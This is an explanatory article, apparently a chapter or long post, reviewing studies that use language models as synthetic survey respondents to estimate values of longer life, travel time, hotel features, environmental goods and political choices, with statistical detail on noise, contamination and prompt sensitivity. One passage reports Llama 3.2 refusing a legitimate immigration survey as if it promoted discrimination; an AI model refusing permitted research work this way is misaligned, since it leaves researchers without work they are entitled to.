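GPT-3.5 Turbo came fairly close to the human value for a gigabyte of laptop memory, which has a published price. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can also estimate how people value things with no market price, such as an extra year of life or a less stressful career. They showed pairs of fictional lives to a large sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's best model, and asked each which life they would prefer for themselves. The results are among the most favourable so far for synthetic respondents.

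Economists usually infer the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. That method relies on workers who may not be typical, who must judge tiny changes in the risk of death, and whose jobs differ from safe ones in other ways too. A choice between completed life stories involves no probabilities. *Living Large or Long* (Chandra, 2025), the public registration of the human survey, gives the aim as estimating how much money people would give up to live an extra year. The choices are still hypothetical, and researchers can't check them against behaviour because nobody gets to pick between two whole lives.

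### The stories and the respondents

A research assistant wrote 28 template stories by early November 2022, half about women and half about men. Each describes a person's work, family, friends, hobbies and death in three to five paragraphs. One sample story is about Mia, a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries. She earns $83,000 a year and dies of meningitis at 73. The other story in the sample pair is about a married pastor who has a household income of $124,000, enjoys mountain biking, goes through a failed adoption and dies of cancer at 79.

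A computer varied five attributes within the stories.

| Attribute | How it varied |
|---|---|
| Household income | Between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical income for the character's occupation |
| Age at death | 60 to 90 |
| Era of birth | Set by the age at death and a year of death between 2000 and 2019 |
| Hardship at work | A quarter of pairs had a sentence about stress, irregular hours or setbacks in one of the stories |
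| Good health | A quarter of pairs had a sentence about good health before the final illness in one of the stories |

The same musician dies at 65 in one version and at 85 in another, so the analyst can separate the effect of a longer life from the appeal of the story. The two characters in a pair always had the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by no more than a factor of five. This produced 21,270 distinct pairs.

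The human respondents came from the online panel Prolific in March and April 2025. Each judged six pairs, and most returned about four weeks later to judge six more, one of which they had already seen. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed a check for AI-generated answers. They then weighted the sample to resemble American adults in age, gender, race, education and income. The final sample had 2,907 respondents and 29,748 choices. Even after weighting, people over 52 made up 35% of the sample, compared with 42% of American adults. The researchers make no claim about other countries.

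GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs, one at a time. The prompt described it only as an adult American over 18. In the direct version, the model had to reply with a single token, A or B. In the reasoned version, it reasoned at a medium setting before answering. In four sample runs on the musician and the pastor, it listed the good and bad points of each life in its reasoning and chose the pastor every time.

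### Predicting a choice better than another person does

GPT-5.4's choice matched a respondent's about 66% of the time in the direct version and 68% in the reasoned version. Two respondents who saw the same pair made the same choice only 61% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues report these figures as correlations of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.22, each roughly the share of cases in which the two choices match minus the share in which they differ.

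A simulator can beat a human predictor by always choosing the more popular story, even if it doesn't understand people better than they understand each other. Suppose 70% of people prefer story A and 30% prefer story B. A simulator that always answers A matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A second random person matches the first only 58% of the time, because both prefer A in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both prefer B in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The simulator is 12 percentage points more accurate without any information about who prefers B. Always choosing the more popular story gives an advantage at every split except an even or unanimous one.

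Even weak models passed this test. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made the same choice as respondents about 63% of the time, although it traded off income against a longer life very differently than people did.

### Separating noise, disagreement and accuracy

Abdel Haq and colleagues recognise this problem and use a statistical model to work out how well GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference. The calculation has three steps.

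The first step estimates the noise in people's answers. Suppose that everyone has a true preference in each pair but answers at random a certain fraction of the time. Two answers from the same person then agree more often than chance only when neither is random, so

correlation between a person's repeated answers = (1 − noise)²

This correlation was 0.489, and its square root is 0.70, so people answered at random about 30% of the time. Half of the random answers match the true preference by chance, so about 15% of all answers are wrong. Clayton and colleagues' repeated political tasks imply the same error rate. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent, answering at random 9% of the time in the direct version and 6% in the reasoned version.

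The second step estimates how much people truly disagree. If a share q of people prefers story A, the chance that two people share a true preference exceeds the chance that they differ by (2q − 1)². This is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 at an even split. Adding noise gives

correlation between two people = (1 − noise)² × average of (2q − 1)²

The correlation between two people was 0.217, and dividing it by 0.489 gives an average of 0.44. To convert this into a typical split, the researchers assume that q varies between pairs according to a symmetric beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, on average, 80% of people truly prefer one story and 20% the other. Because of noise, a survey would record 71% and 29%.

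The third step compares GPT-5.4 with a simulator that always identifies the majority's preference. If the simulator's answers had no noise, they would correlate with human choices at 0.70 × (0.80 − 0.20), or just over 0.41. With as much noise as GPT-5.4's direct answers, they would correlate at 0.38. GPT-5.4's direct answers correlated at 0.33, which is 86% of 0.38. Its reasoned answers correlated at 0.36, which is 92% of the 0.39 the simulator would reach with the same noise as those answers. The researchers use these ratios as estimates of how often the model correctly infers the majority preference.

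The table shows the results on one scale. The last two figures that depend on true preferences, those for the majority and the individual, come from the statistical model.

| Predictor of one person's choice | Share of choices matched |
|---|---|
| A coin flip | 50% |
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 68% |
| The majority's true preference | 71% |
| The same person four weeks later | 74% |
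| The person's own true preference | 85% |

GPT-5.4 therefore did almost as well as any simulator could by predicting the same answer for everyone. Getting the remaining 14 points, from 71% to 85%, requires knowing how individuals differ from the majority.

The estimates of 86% and 92% are quite uncertain, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points, mainly because relatively few respondents saw the same pair. The data are consistent with the model always finding the majority preference, but the 95% intervals also include rates below 70%.

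The estimates also depend on the assumed spread of opinion. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, the same correlations would give 77% and 82%. The statistical model also assumes that the majority preference is equally easy to infer in every pair. GPT-5.4 probably does better when the majority is large, and those pairs contribute most to the correlation, so its success rate across all pairs may be lower than the estimates. The statistical model treats each failure as a coin flip, which picks the majority's story half the time, so the estimates, if taken at face value, imply that GPT-5.4's non-random answers favour that story in about 93% and 96% of pairs.

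### The value of a whole story

GPT-5.4 could choose the more popular story without making the same trade-offs as people. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate how much each of the five attributes and each of the 28 stories contributed to the choices. The regression uses the logarithm of income, so the income weight measures the effect of proportional changes. Dividing a story's weight by the income weight gives the story's value in terms of income. A value of 0.5 means that the story adds as much appeal, relative to the average story, as a 65% higher income would, because exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65.

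If GPT-5.4 valued the stories as people do, its values plotted against theirs would lie along a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.00 for direct answers (95% interval 0.60 to 1.40) and 1.28 for reasoned answers (0.74 to 1.83). The human values accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's values for direct answers and 58% for reasoned answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues say the slope of exactly 1.00 is probably a coincidence. Noise in the human values tends to flatten the line, so the true slope may be somewhat steeper.

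This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 and Americans favour the same kinds of life to a similar degree. The reasons are less clear, because each story combines a career, a family, hobbies and a cause of death, and 28 stories are too few to separate their effects. A model could do well by choosing whichever story sounds happier, as long as people tend to do the same. The randomised attributes are a stricter test because the age at death can change while the rest of the text stays the same.

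### The value of a longer life and of hardship at work

All five attributes affected GPT-5.4's choices in the same direction as people's. The trade-offs can be compared for only two of them, longevity and hardship at work, because the human estimates for good health and era of birth were too imprecise. For good health, the standard error was larger than the estimate.

In the direct version, GPT-5.4 weighted longevity 1.84 times as heavily as people did and income 1.27 times as heavily. Relative to income, it therefore valued a longer life about 1.4 times as much as people did (1.84 / 1.27). Less noise alone would make all of the model's weights about 1.3 times as large as people's, but this would not change the ratio between them. The income weight is close to 1.3 times the human weight, while the longevity weight is well above that.

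The paper reports the valuations only as percentage differences from the human ones. The table below converts these to dollars by assuming, for illustration, that each human valuation is $1,000 of annual income. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Attribute | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | $1,000 | $1,440 ($980 to $1,910) | $2,260 ($1,390 to $3,140) |
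| Hardship at work | $1,000 | $680 ($340 to $1,030) | $1,750 ($810 to $2,690) |

Both direct estimates are within 50% of the human value, and neither differs from it by a statistically significant amount. That doesn't prove the values are equal, and smaller samples would have made a significant difference even harder to find. The interval for longevity runs from roughly the human value to nearly double it. To show that the values are equal for practical purposes, researchers would choose a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval falls inside it. Neither estimate would pass this test with a tolerance of 50%.

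Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices and worse at estimating trade-offs. With reasoning, the value it placed on a longer life was more than twice the human value, a statistically significant difference. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, whereas people weigh income against longevity more by intuition. Income seems to have been a large part of the problem, because the model with reasoning gave it only 0.89 times the human weight, even though less noise should have raised that weight. An income weight that is too low inflates every valuation, including those of the stories.

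### Other models and more detailed prompts

The researchers also tested six older or smaller OpenAI models on the same pairs. Of these, o3 and o4 mini reason before answering. The last two columns show how far each model's value was from the human value, and an asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Choices matched | Slope for stories | Longer life | Hardship at work |
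|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 66% | 1.00 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 68% | 1.28 | +126%* | +75% |
| o3 | 68% | 1.76* | +42% | +76% |
| o4 mini | 65% | 1.12 | +21% | +65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 1.02 | −31%* | −31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 0.64* | −51%* | −45%* |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 1.30 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.90 | −72%* | +34% |

The two small GPT models did worst overall, but newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4o came closest to the human values for both attributes, although it is older than GPT-5.4 and matched fewer individual choices. Across models from a single company, estimates of the value of a longer life ranged from 72% below the human figure to 126% above it. A researcher without human data could not have known which estimate to use.

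In the direct version, the order of the stories affected GPT-5.4's choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. The researchers had chosen the labels A and B because they caused little bias in an earlier test with GPT-4o, so a check on one model evidently does not hold for the next. Their regression adjusts for order, and the random order keeps the bias from systematically favouring any story. But asking about each pair in both orders might have improved the match with individual choices.

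Giving GPT-5.4 more information about the respondents did not help much. The researchers first added each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children to the prompt, then their answers to eight questions about attitudes, including how important they find a long life and financial comfort. With all of this information, the share of choices matched rose from 66% to 68% in the direct version and fell from 68% to 67% in the reasoned version.

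Adding the respondent's details and attitudes to the prompt did change the model's answers. In the direct version, the model repeated its original choice about 92% of the time when given the same prompt again, but only 82% of the time when the prompt included this information. The changes rarely brought its answers closer to the respondent's choice. The study therefore supports claims about the average American, but not predictions about particular people.

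This also weakens Abdel Haq and colleagues' suggestion that language models might recover the preferences of people nobody can survey, such as past generations, from the texts they left behind. A model that gains so little from a living person's stated attitudes may not do better with a historical persona, and there is no survey to check it against.

### Ruling out recall of the results

Contamination, where a survey's results are in the model's training data, is a particular risk with well-known surveys. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions accurately, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

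*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) describes when contamination makes a model look better than it is. The test material must be more likely than other material to appear in the training data, and the model must perform better on material that appears there. Companies rarely disclose their training data in full, so outsiders usually cannot check directly whether it contains the test material, and they need a test whose answers could not have been in it.

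Abdel Haq and colleagues questioned the model before they published the human results, so it is implausible that the model learned those results in training. Its knowledge cutoff alone would not rule this out, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025, several months after the first wave of the survey. The study's registration had been public since 21 March 2025, but it described the design, including the ranges of income and age at death, and contained no results. The researchers also kept the sample stories in their paper out of the experiment, so that the real ones would be less likely to appear online. A respondent could still have posted a story, but that would not have revealed the average trade-offs, which can be found only by analysing thousands of choices.

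The precaution rules out recall of this survey, but GPT-5.4 may still have drawn on other research. Economists have published many estimates of the value of a longer life, and some are probably in its training data. The researchers suggest that a model could learn what people value from novels, obituaries and online discussions, but their experiment cannot separate the influence of these sources from that of published studies. The source matters little to someone who only wants an accurate forecast, but it matters for preferences that nobody has studied.

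Another way to exclude contamination is to test a model on data from after its training cutoff. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tested openly available models with documented cutoffs on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey. The models predicted facts about people from short descriptions of them. The study measured their performance by the number of human observations a conventional statistical model would need to predict equally well. That number was about 20 for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership, so even without contamination, a model's usefulness varies greatly between questions.

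Using unpublished results gives more certainty that a model hasn't seen them than relying on its training cutoff date. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which tested forecasts based on the registrations and analysis plans of experiments, acknowledges that the models may have known some results despite their cutoffs. The risk is greater when researchers repeat famous political experiments whose results have been in print for years. Now that the life-story paper is public, later models may be trained on its findings, so researchers will need new human answers to test them.

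## Travel time, hotel rooms and nature compared with published human values

Economists have spent decades estimating what people would pay for a shorter drive, a better hotel room or a protected forest. A researcher can give one of these surveys to a language model, estimate the model's willingness to pay and compare it with the published human figure. This saves the cost of recruiting people and makes it practical to test many models or cover many countries at once.

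This comparison is weaker than one with a matched human sample. The old survey covered a particular place and year, so a gap between its respondents' values and the model's may partly reflect changes in wages, prices and tastes since then. Published papers also report mostly averages, so researchers can compare trade-offs but usually not individual choices or the noise in them. The published values may also have been in the model's training data. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided this risk by questioning GPT-5.4 before they released their human results.

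### The value of an hour on the road

Transport planners need to know what people would pay to save an hour of travel, because this value largely determines whether a faster road is worth its cost. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) estimated this value for GPT-4o using a survey that Calfee and colleagues published in 2001. The respondent ranks 13 versions of the same drive, ranging from a free 40-minute trip on a road with trucks to a $4, 10-minute trip on a road without them. A second list of 13 has travel times and costs that are 50% higher.

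The study used a full factorial design that combined every level of each factor with every level of the others. The personas had one of four wages between $15 and $50 an hour, and varied in age, sex and education. The trip was for business, commuting, leisure or a personal errand, and the options came in six price ranges. This gave 768 combinations, and GPT-4o produced 60 rankings for each, or about 46,000 in all, at a temperature of 1.

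A ranking contains more information than a single choice. The analysis treats it as a series of choices in which the respondent picks the best of 13 options, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. Multiplying the 12 logit probabilities gives the probability of the whole ranking. The value of time is the weight on travel time divided by the weight on cost.

With 2001 prices, GPT-4o valued an hour at $7.92 on average. The human estimates from Calfee and colleagues, adjusted for inflation, range from $6.02 to $10.56. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model and people make a similar trade-off between time and money.

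The results for the other price ranges make this match much less impressive. In five more versions of the survey, the researchers kept the travel times fixed and multiplied all costs by a common factor. The table shows what their regressions imply for one persona, a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip.

| Average price of an hour saved in the survey | GPT-4o's value of an hour |
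|---|---|
| $6.60 (original survey) | $8.00 |
| $9.70 | $10.90 |
| $19.40 | $20.10 |
| $29.10 | $27.60 |
| $38.80 | $34.10 |
| $48.50 | $43.00 |

A driver with a fixed value of time would rank the fast options lower as they became more expensive, and the estimated value of time would stay the same in every row. A driver who ignored the size of the prices would give the same ranking each time, so their estimated value of time would rise fivefold between the $9.70 and $48.50 versions because all the costs did. GPT-4o's estimate rose 3.9-fold, so its rankings were much closer to the second driver's.

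People's values also tend to rise with the prices in a survey, and Yan and colleagues count this effect as another similarity. But they compare only its direction with the human evidence, not its size. They consider the $29.10 version closer to current tolls and commuting times, but using it alone would have put the estimate far above the range from 2001. People might also have given higher values at those prices, but no human sample answered that version, so it is unknown how much of the rise matches human behavior.

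The model probably didn't match the published figure at $7.92 by recalling it, because a remembered value would not change with the prices. The model may have inferred a normal toll from the prices, much as GPT-4o mini inferred the prices of rival groceries. The estimates would also change with the prices if the model partly copied the sample ranking that the prompt included to show the format.

The persona's income had too little effect on the value of time. Raising the wage from $15 to $50 an hour increased the value of an hour saved by only 30%, from $6.74 to $8.77. GPT-4o's income elasticity, the percentage change in the value of time when income rises by 1%, was between 0.16 and 0.27 across the price ranges, which Yan and colleagues describe as significantly below the human figures. The lowest-paid personas would give up 45% of an hour's wage to save an hour, while the human estimates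 are between 14% and 26%. A toll forecast based on these answers would probably overstate how many low-paid drivers would use the fast lane.

The purpose of the trip had a small and plausible effect. GPT-4o's value of an hour of travel time was 10% to 14% lower for leisure trips than for business trips, and 5% to 11% lower for personal errands. Its value for commuting was close to that for business travel. Values were 3% to 7% higher for male personas than for female ones, and age made little difference. Among people, the income elasticity differs between business trips, commuting and other travel, but GPT-4o's was nearly the same for all of them. The study tested only GPT-4o.

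### Rooms in a Hong Kong hotel

The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues takes its human values from a guest survey that Masiero, Heo and Pan published in 2015. Reusens and colleagues paired the 480 possible rooms at random to form 240 dilemmas, using each room once. They then gave the models every pair again with the two rooms swapped. The table shows results from this second run, when the models had no information about the user. Values are in Hong Kong dollars, except in the last two rows, which give logit weights.

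| Feature | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 193 | 365 | 241 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 28 | 4 | 11 |
| Access to the club lounge | 437 | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 517 | 211 | 157 |
| Loan of a smartphone | 164 | 1,259 | 378 | 190 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,234 | 747 | 403 |
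| *Weight on price* | | −1.65 | −3.54 | −10.67 |
| *Weight on being listed second* | | −1.93 | 0.83 | −2.89 |

Each weight is for a change of one standard deviation, a measure of how much an attribute typically varies, so the weights must be rescaled before they can be converted into money. Gemini's weight on lounge access was 6.83. A yes-or-no attribute that is equally likely to be either has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the weight for having access is 6.83 / 0.5 = 13.66. The weight on price was −10.67 and the standard deviation of price is about HK$566, so the weight per dollar is −10.67 / 566 = −0.01885. Dividing 13.66 by 0.01885 gives a value of HK$725 for lounge access.

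Guests cared most about the harbour view, but all three models put the lounge first and valued the view at less than half the human figure. The models also overvalued free cancellation, Gemini by a factor of three and Llama by a factor of ten. Gemini came closest to the guests overall. Adjusting the human values for inflation raises them by about 18%, too little to explain these differences.

Other changes since 2015 could explain some of these differences. For instance, travellers may care more about refunds after the cancellations of the pandemic, which a survey of current guests could test. Changes since 2015 are less likely to explain the low value of the view.

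The wording of the prompt is a better explanation. It described the lounge at some length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, but the view in only a few words. When the researchers removed the lounge details, the lounge's value fell by almost half in every model. When they added a passage about beautiful boats and sunsets to the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama. That would take GPT-4o's value for the view from well below the human figure to above it. A comparison with published values therefore depends on how the prompt describes each feature, and the people in the original survey did not read the same text.

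Other changes to the prompt mattered less, at least for the strongest model. Gemini's values stayed fairly stable across three rewordings of the room descriptions and a new random pairing of the rooms, while Llama's varied widely and sometimes turned negative. Giving prices in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars did not change the general pattern, although GPT-4o's already high value for the lounge rose further.

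### The order of the options

Swapping the two rooms did not change the main pattern, but it changed individual estimates. GPT-4o's value for the harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and its value for the lounge rose from HK$1,349 to HK$1,473. Llama's value for the lounge fell from HK$1,874 to HK$1,529. The logit formula includes a weight for position, so in principle the other estimates should have stayed the same. But there were only 240 choices, and price alone probably decided many of them, so a few changed answers can shift the value of a minor feature considerably.

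Dividing the weight on being listed second by the price weight expresses the effect of position in money. Llama's choices imply a willingness to pay about HK$660 more for a room because it was listed first, compared with about HK$960 in the original order. Both amounts are higher than the HK$437 that guests would pay for the lounge.

Gemini and GPT-4o showed no significant preference for either position in the original order. After the swap, Gemini favoured the room listed first by the equivalent of roughly HK$150, and GPT-4o favoured the room listed second by roughly HK$130. These amounts are small compared with room prices of HK$1,600 and more, but Gemini's choices follow its weights so closely that HK$150 would make it pick the first of two identical rooms about 95% of the time.

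Smaller models did much worse. Reusens and colleagues also tried Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Anthropic's Haiku, but left them out of the main results. Across these models, they found choices that depended heavily on the order and were barely explained by the attributes, as well as price weights with the wrong sign. The published comparison therefore covers only models that met a basic standard of coherence, and a company that picks a small model to save money shouldn't expect similar results.

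### Describing the user or the user's past choices

A travel assistant normally knows something about its user, so Reusens and colleagues added a persona, up to three earlier bookings, or both to the prompt. The table shows the effect on the value of the lounge, in Hong Kong dollars, with the rooms in their original order. In the persona rows, the human column gives the value that real business and leisure travellers placed on the lounge.

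| What the prompt included | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 |
| Business traveller | 513 | 9,746 | 12,730 |
| Student on a tight budget | 411 | −190 | 160 |
| Student, and three choices of the cheaper room | 411 | 181 | 243 |
| Three choices of the more expensive room | | about 12,000 | about 11,500 |

Real business travellers valued the lounge about 25% more than leisure travellers did. The models greatly exaggerated this difference. With the student persona, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs. This left too few choices of the more expensive room to estimate sensible values, and some estimates were negative.

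The personas contained instructions as well as facts. The student wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", and the business traveller's company was paying for everything, which was surely not true of every business guest in 2015. Yan and colleagues' study described drivers only by their wage, and GPT-4o responded too weakly. A persona can evidently have too much or too little effect, depending on how directly it states the person's preferences.

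Showing the models three past choices of the cheaper room brought their values closer to the human values than any other set of examples did. This may not mean that the models learned from the user's behaviour, because their values were too high to begin with and anything that pushed them down would have improved the match. Showing the models three choices of the more expensive room moved their values further from the human ones. When Gemini received these choices together with the business persona, a higher price made it more likely to choose a room. Reusens and colleagues suggest that it equated a high price with comfort.

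### Forests, clean air and carbon

Economists also use choice experiments to value things that nobody buys, such as a wildlife habitat, by including a tax or fee as an attribute. *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* summarises Jaung's comparison across 21 countries, which *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* has accepted for publication. Jaung collected published choice experiments on goods such as forests, clean air and waste reduction, gave the same scenarios to three open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), and compared the models' willingness to pay with the published human values.

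The models' valuations of the environment were higher than people's across countries and types of environmental good, and the gap was largest in Western countries. The gap was also especially large for non-use values, which people place on nature without using it themselves, for example because they want a species to exist or their grandchildren to inherit a forest. The summary gives the direction of these gaps but not their size. The three models also differed from one another. Jaung suggests that the training text may overrepresent the concern for nature common in wealthy societies.

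A simpler explanation is that the models may give too little weight to cost, which would inflate all their values, as GPT-5.4's low income weight did when it reasoned about life stories. A researcher could test this by having the same models choose between ordinary products and checking whether those values are also too high. The concern is real for this group of models because it includes Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Reusens and colleagues left out. The human values may also be too high because the payments were hypothetical, in which case the models are even further from what people would really pay.

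Attitude surveys involve no payment, so they avoid the problem of the price weight. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put 17 questions from Germany's official survey of environmental awareness to 31 models and compared the answers with those of 2,552 Germans surveyed in 2024. Some questions ask about feelings, such as worry about the world we are leaving to future generations. Others ask for judgements, such as whether people should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. Nineteen models scored greener than the average German on both types of question, and only four scored less green on both. Most differences were moderate, with 22 models within one standard deviation of the human average. Scores had no clear relationship with a model's size or country of origin.

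Kunkel and colleagues also asked the models directly what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost. Most answered between €50 and €200, well below the €300 of climate damage per tonne that the German Environment Agency calculates. Eleven models answered €100 or less, roughly in line with the price of European emission permits. Despite their green attitudes, the models did not put a high price on carbon, and across models, willingness to pay was only weakly related to the other measures.

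These prices are poor evidence either way. They come from direct questions rather than choices, and the researchers had no answers from the German public to compare them with. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into them, because a model's willingness to pay for ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for an answer in billions or trillions.

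The attitude scores also depended on who the user claimed to be. Kunkel and colleagues assigned three models a series of roles, such as a chief financial officer or an employee of an environmental group, and in a separate test had the user claim the same roles. When the user claimed a role, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores changed by an average of 1.9 points on the ten-point scales, and GPT-5.2's by 0.7. When the prompt named one of the five attitude groups found in the German survey, all three models' scores differed from that group's actual position by about two points on average. That is a large error, given that the 31 models' ordinary scores all fell between 6 and 10.

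In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) gave models established surveys about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Consistent with the German results, the models were more willing than professional and retail investors to give up financial returns for improvements in these areas. Their views were also highly uniform, while investors disagreed with one another. Models therefore probably tend to express greener preferences than people, though how much more they would pay is still unclear.

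### Delayed payments and lotteries

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2024), one of the earliest comparisons with published human values, tested patience by offering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Both models were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 took the earlier payment almost regardless of the amounts, while GPT-4 weighed the amounts but chose to wait only for a much larger reward than people typically require. The models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often use the present tense to talk about the future. Researchers have since given newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, survey questions about economic preferences, but nobody seems to have directly repeated the delayed-payment choices on the leading models of 2026.

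Language also affected the results of a later test of risk preferences. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, with those of real respondents. Both models' choices were further from the human ones in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. Translating a survey into the respondents' own language can therefore make the simulation less accurate.

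## Six political choice experiments repeated with synthetic respondents

Political scientists often publish every respondent's answers from their choice experiments, along with facts about the respondents. Researchers can then compare a simulator's choices with those of individual people, which they can't do with the published averages for travel time and hotel rooms. Hung and colleagues used such data from six well-known studies to test most of the ladder of fidelity claims at once.

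The six studies come from the eight that Clayton and colleagues had repeated with new human respondents. The other two were left out because their raw data could not be obtained. The new respondents closely reproduced the published results of all eight, so if synthetic respondents fail to do the same, fragile original findings are unlikely to be the reason. The six studies are about immigrants (Hainmueller and Hopkins), global climate agreements (Bechtel and Scheve), housing (Hankinson), climate migration (Arias and Blair) and political candidates (Ono and Burden; Teele, Kalla and Rosenbluth). Some ran in two countries or covered several political offices, so there are 13 set-ups in total.

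Each synthetic respondent had a demographic persona, such as a 35-year-old college-educated Californian man with a middle income and centrist politics, and judged the same pairs as one real participant. The prompt described the task as an academic simulation and told the model not to refuse, because Llama 3.2 had misclassified the immigration survey as an attempt to promote discrimination. The model gave its choice before its reasons, so the written reasons could not influence the choice.

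The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All ran at a temperature of 0.5, and also at 0 and 1 in four of the studies, for a total of 165 runs. The housing results deserve less weight because the original data do not include how the profiles were paired.

### Shares of single levels

The easiest test looks at one attribute at a time. Among the immigrants that people chose, some share were women, some share were doctors and so on, and the synthetic respondents' choices should have similar shares. The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two sets of shares are, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap:

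H = √(sum of (√p − √q)² over all levels) / √2

Here p is the human share of a level and q is the synthetic share. Hung and colleagues averaged the distance over all attributes and required the upper end of its 95% interval to be below 0.3. They also required the human and synthetic shares to correlate at more than 0.7 across all levels, again allowing for uncertainty. Every model passed both tests in all 13 set-ups.

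Both tests are very easy to pass, however. If women made up 60% of the immigrants chosen by people and 40% of those chosen by a model, the two would have opposite preferences, but the Hellinger distance would be just 0.14. The correlation is high partly because attributes have different numbers of possible values. The immigration study has two genders and ten countries of origin, so each gender has a share near 50% and each country a share near 10%, even if the respondent chooses at random. The preregistered plan was to apply the Hellinger distance to whole profiles, but the researchers switched to single attributes because whole profiles are repeated so rarely that the distance would have been close to its maximum.

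### Combinations of levels

A simulator can match how often people choose each level and still choose the wrong combinations of levels. Suppose a city asks residents to choose between buildings that are either low or tall, with either affordable or market-rate flats. All four combinations appear equally often. The table shows 100 chosen buildings from each of two invented samples.

| Chosen building | People | Synthetic respondents |
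|---|---|---|
| Low, market-rate | 35 | 25 |
| Low, affordable | 20 | 30 |
| Tall, market-rate | 10 | 20 |
| Tall, affordable | 35 | 25 |
| *All low buildings* | 55 | 55 |
| *All affordable buildings* | 55 | 55 |

The shares of low and affordable buildings are the same in both samples. The AMCEs, the average effects of each level on the chance of being chosen, are also the same, at 10 percentage points for each feature. But people like tall buildings only if the flats are affordable, and they prefer low buildings with market-rate flats. The synthetic respondents slightly prefer affordable flats in any building. A city that relied on the synthetic respondents would propose a low, affordable building, which people choose only 40% of the time it appears.

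Hung and colleagues compared whole profiles with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. Imagine a pile of earth for each profile, as high as the number of times respondents chose it. The distance is the least work it takes to turn the human piles into the synthetic ones:

W = smallest possible sum of (share moved from profile i to profile j) × (distance from i to j)

Two profiles are further apart if they differ on more attributes. In the example, 20 of the 100 choices have to move to a profile that differs on one attribute, so the average is 0.2 attribute changes per choice.

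Two samples of people from the same population would also differ by chance. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, explains that these chance differences cannot cancel out, because differences in either direction add to the earth mover's distance. The problem grows with the number of possible profiles, and six attributes with three levels each make 729. To correct for it, the researchers randomly reassigned respondents to the human and synthetic groups 2,000 times and recalculated the distance each time. A model fails only if its actual distance is larger than nearly all of the recalculated distances.

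| Study | Choices per distinct profile | Models that passed at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate agreements | 12.1 | None |
| Housing | 2.9 | None |
| Candidates (Teele and colleagues) | 2.6 to 2.9 | Llama 3.2 only |
| Climate migration | 1.9 | All five |
| Immigration | 1.1 | None |
| Candidates (Ono and Burden) | 1.0 | All five |

Across all temperatures, 121 of the 165 runs differed significantly from the human data after the correction. The correction changed whether the difference was significant in only five runs.

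Almost every chosen profile in Ono and Burden's study was unique, so the test could hardly have detected a difference, and passing it means little. Llama 3.2 passed in more cases than any other model but was the worst at predicting individual choices.

The failures are more informative, but they do not prove that the models combined attributes wrongly. This test checks for any difference, while the test of single levels allows large ones, so a model that only exaggerated the effect of each attribute could pass the single-level test and fail this one. Hung and colleagues suggest that models replace varied opinions with a typical answer and so lose the way people trade one attribute against another. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the models exaggerated each effect.

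### Individual choices

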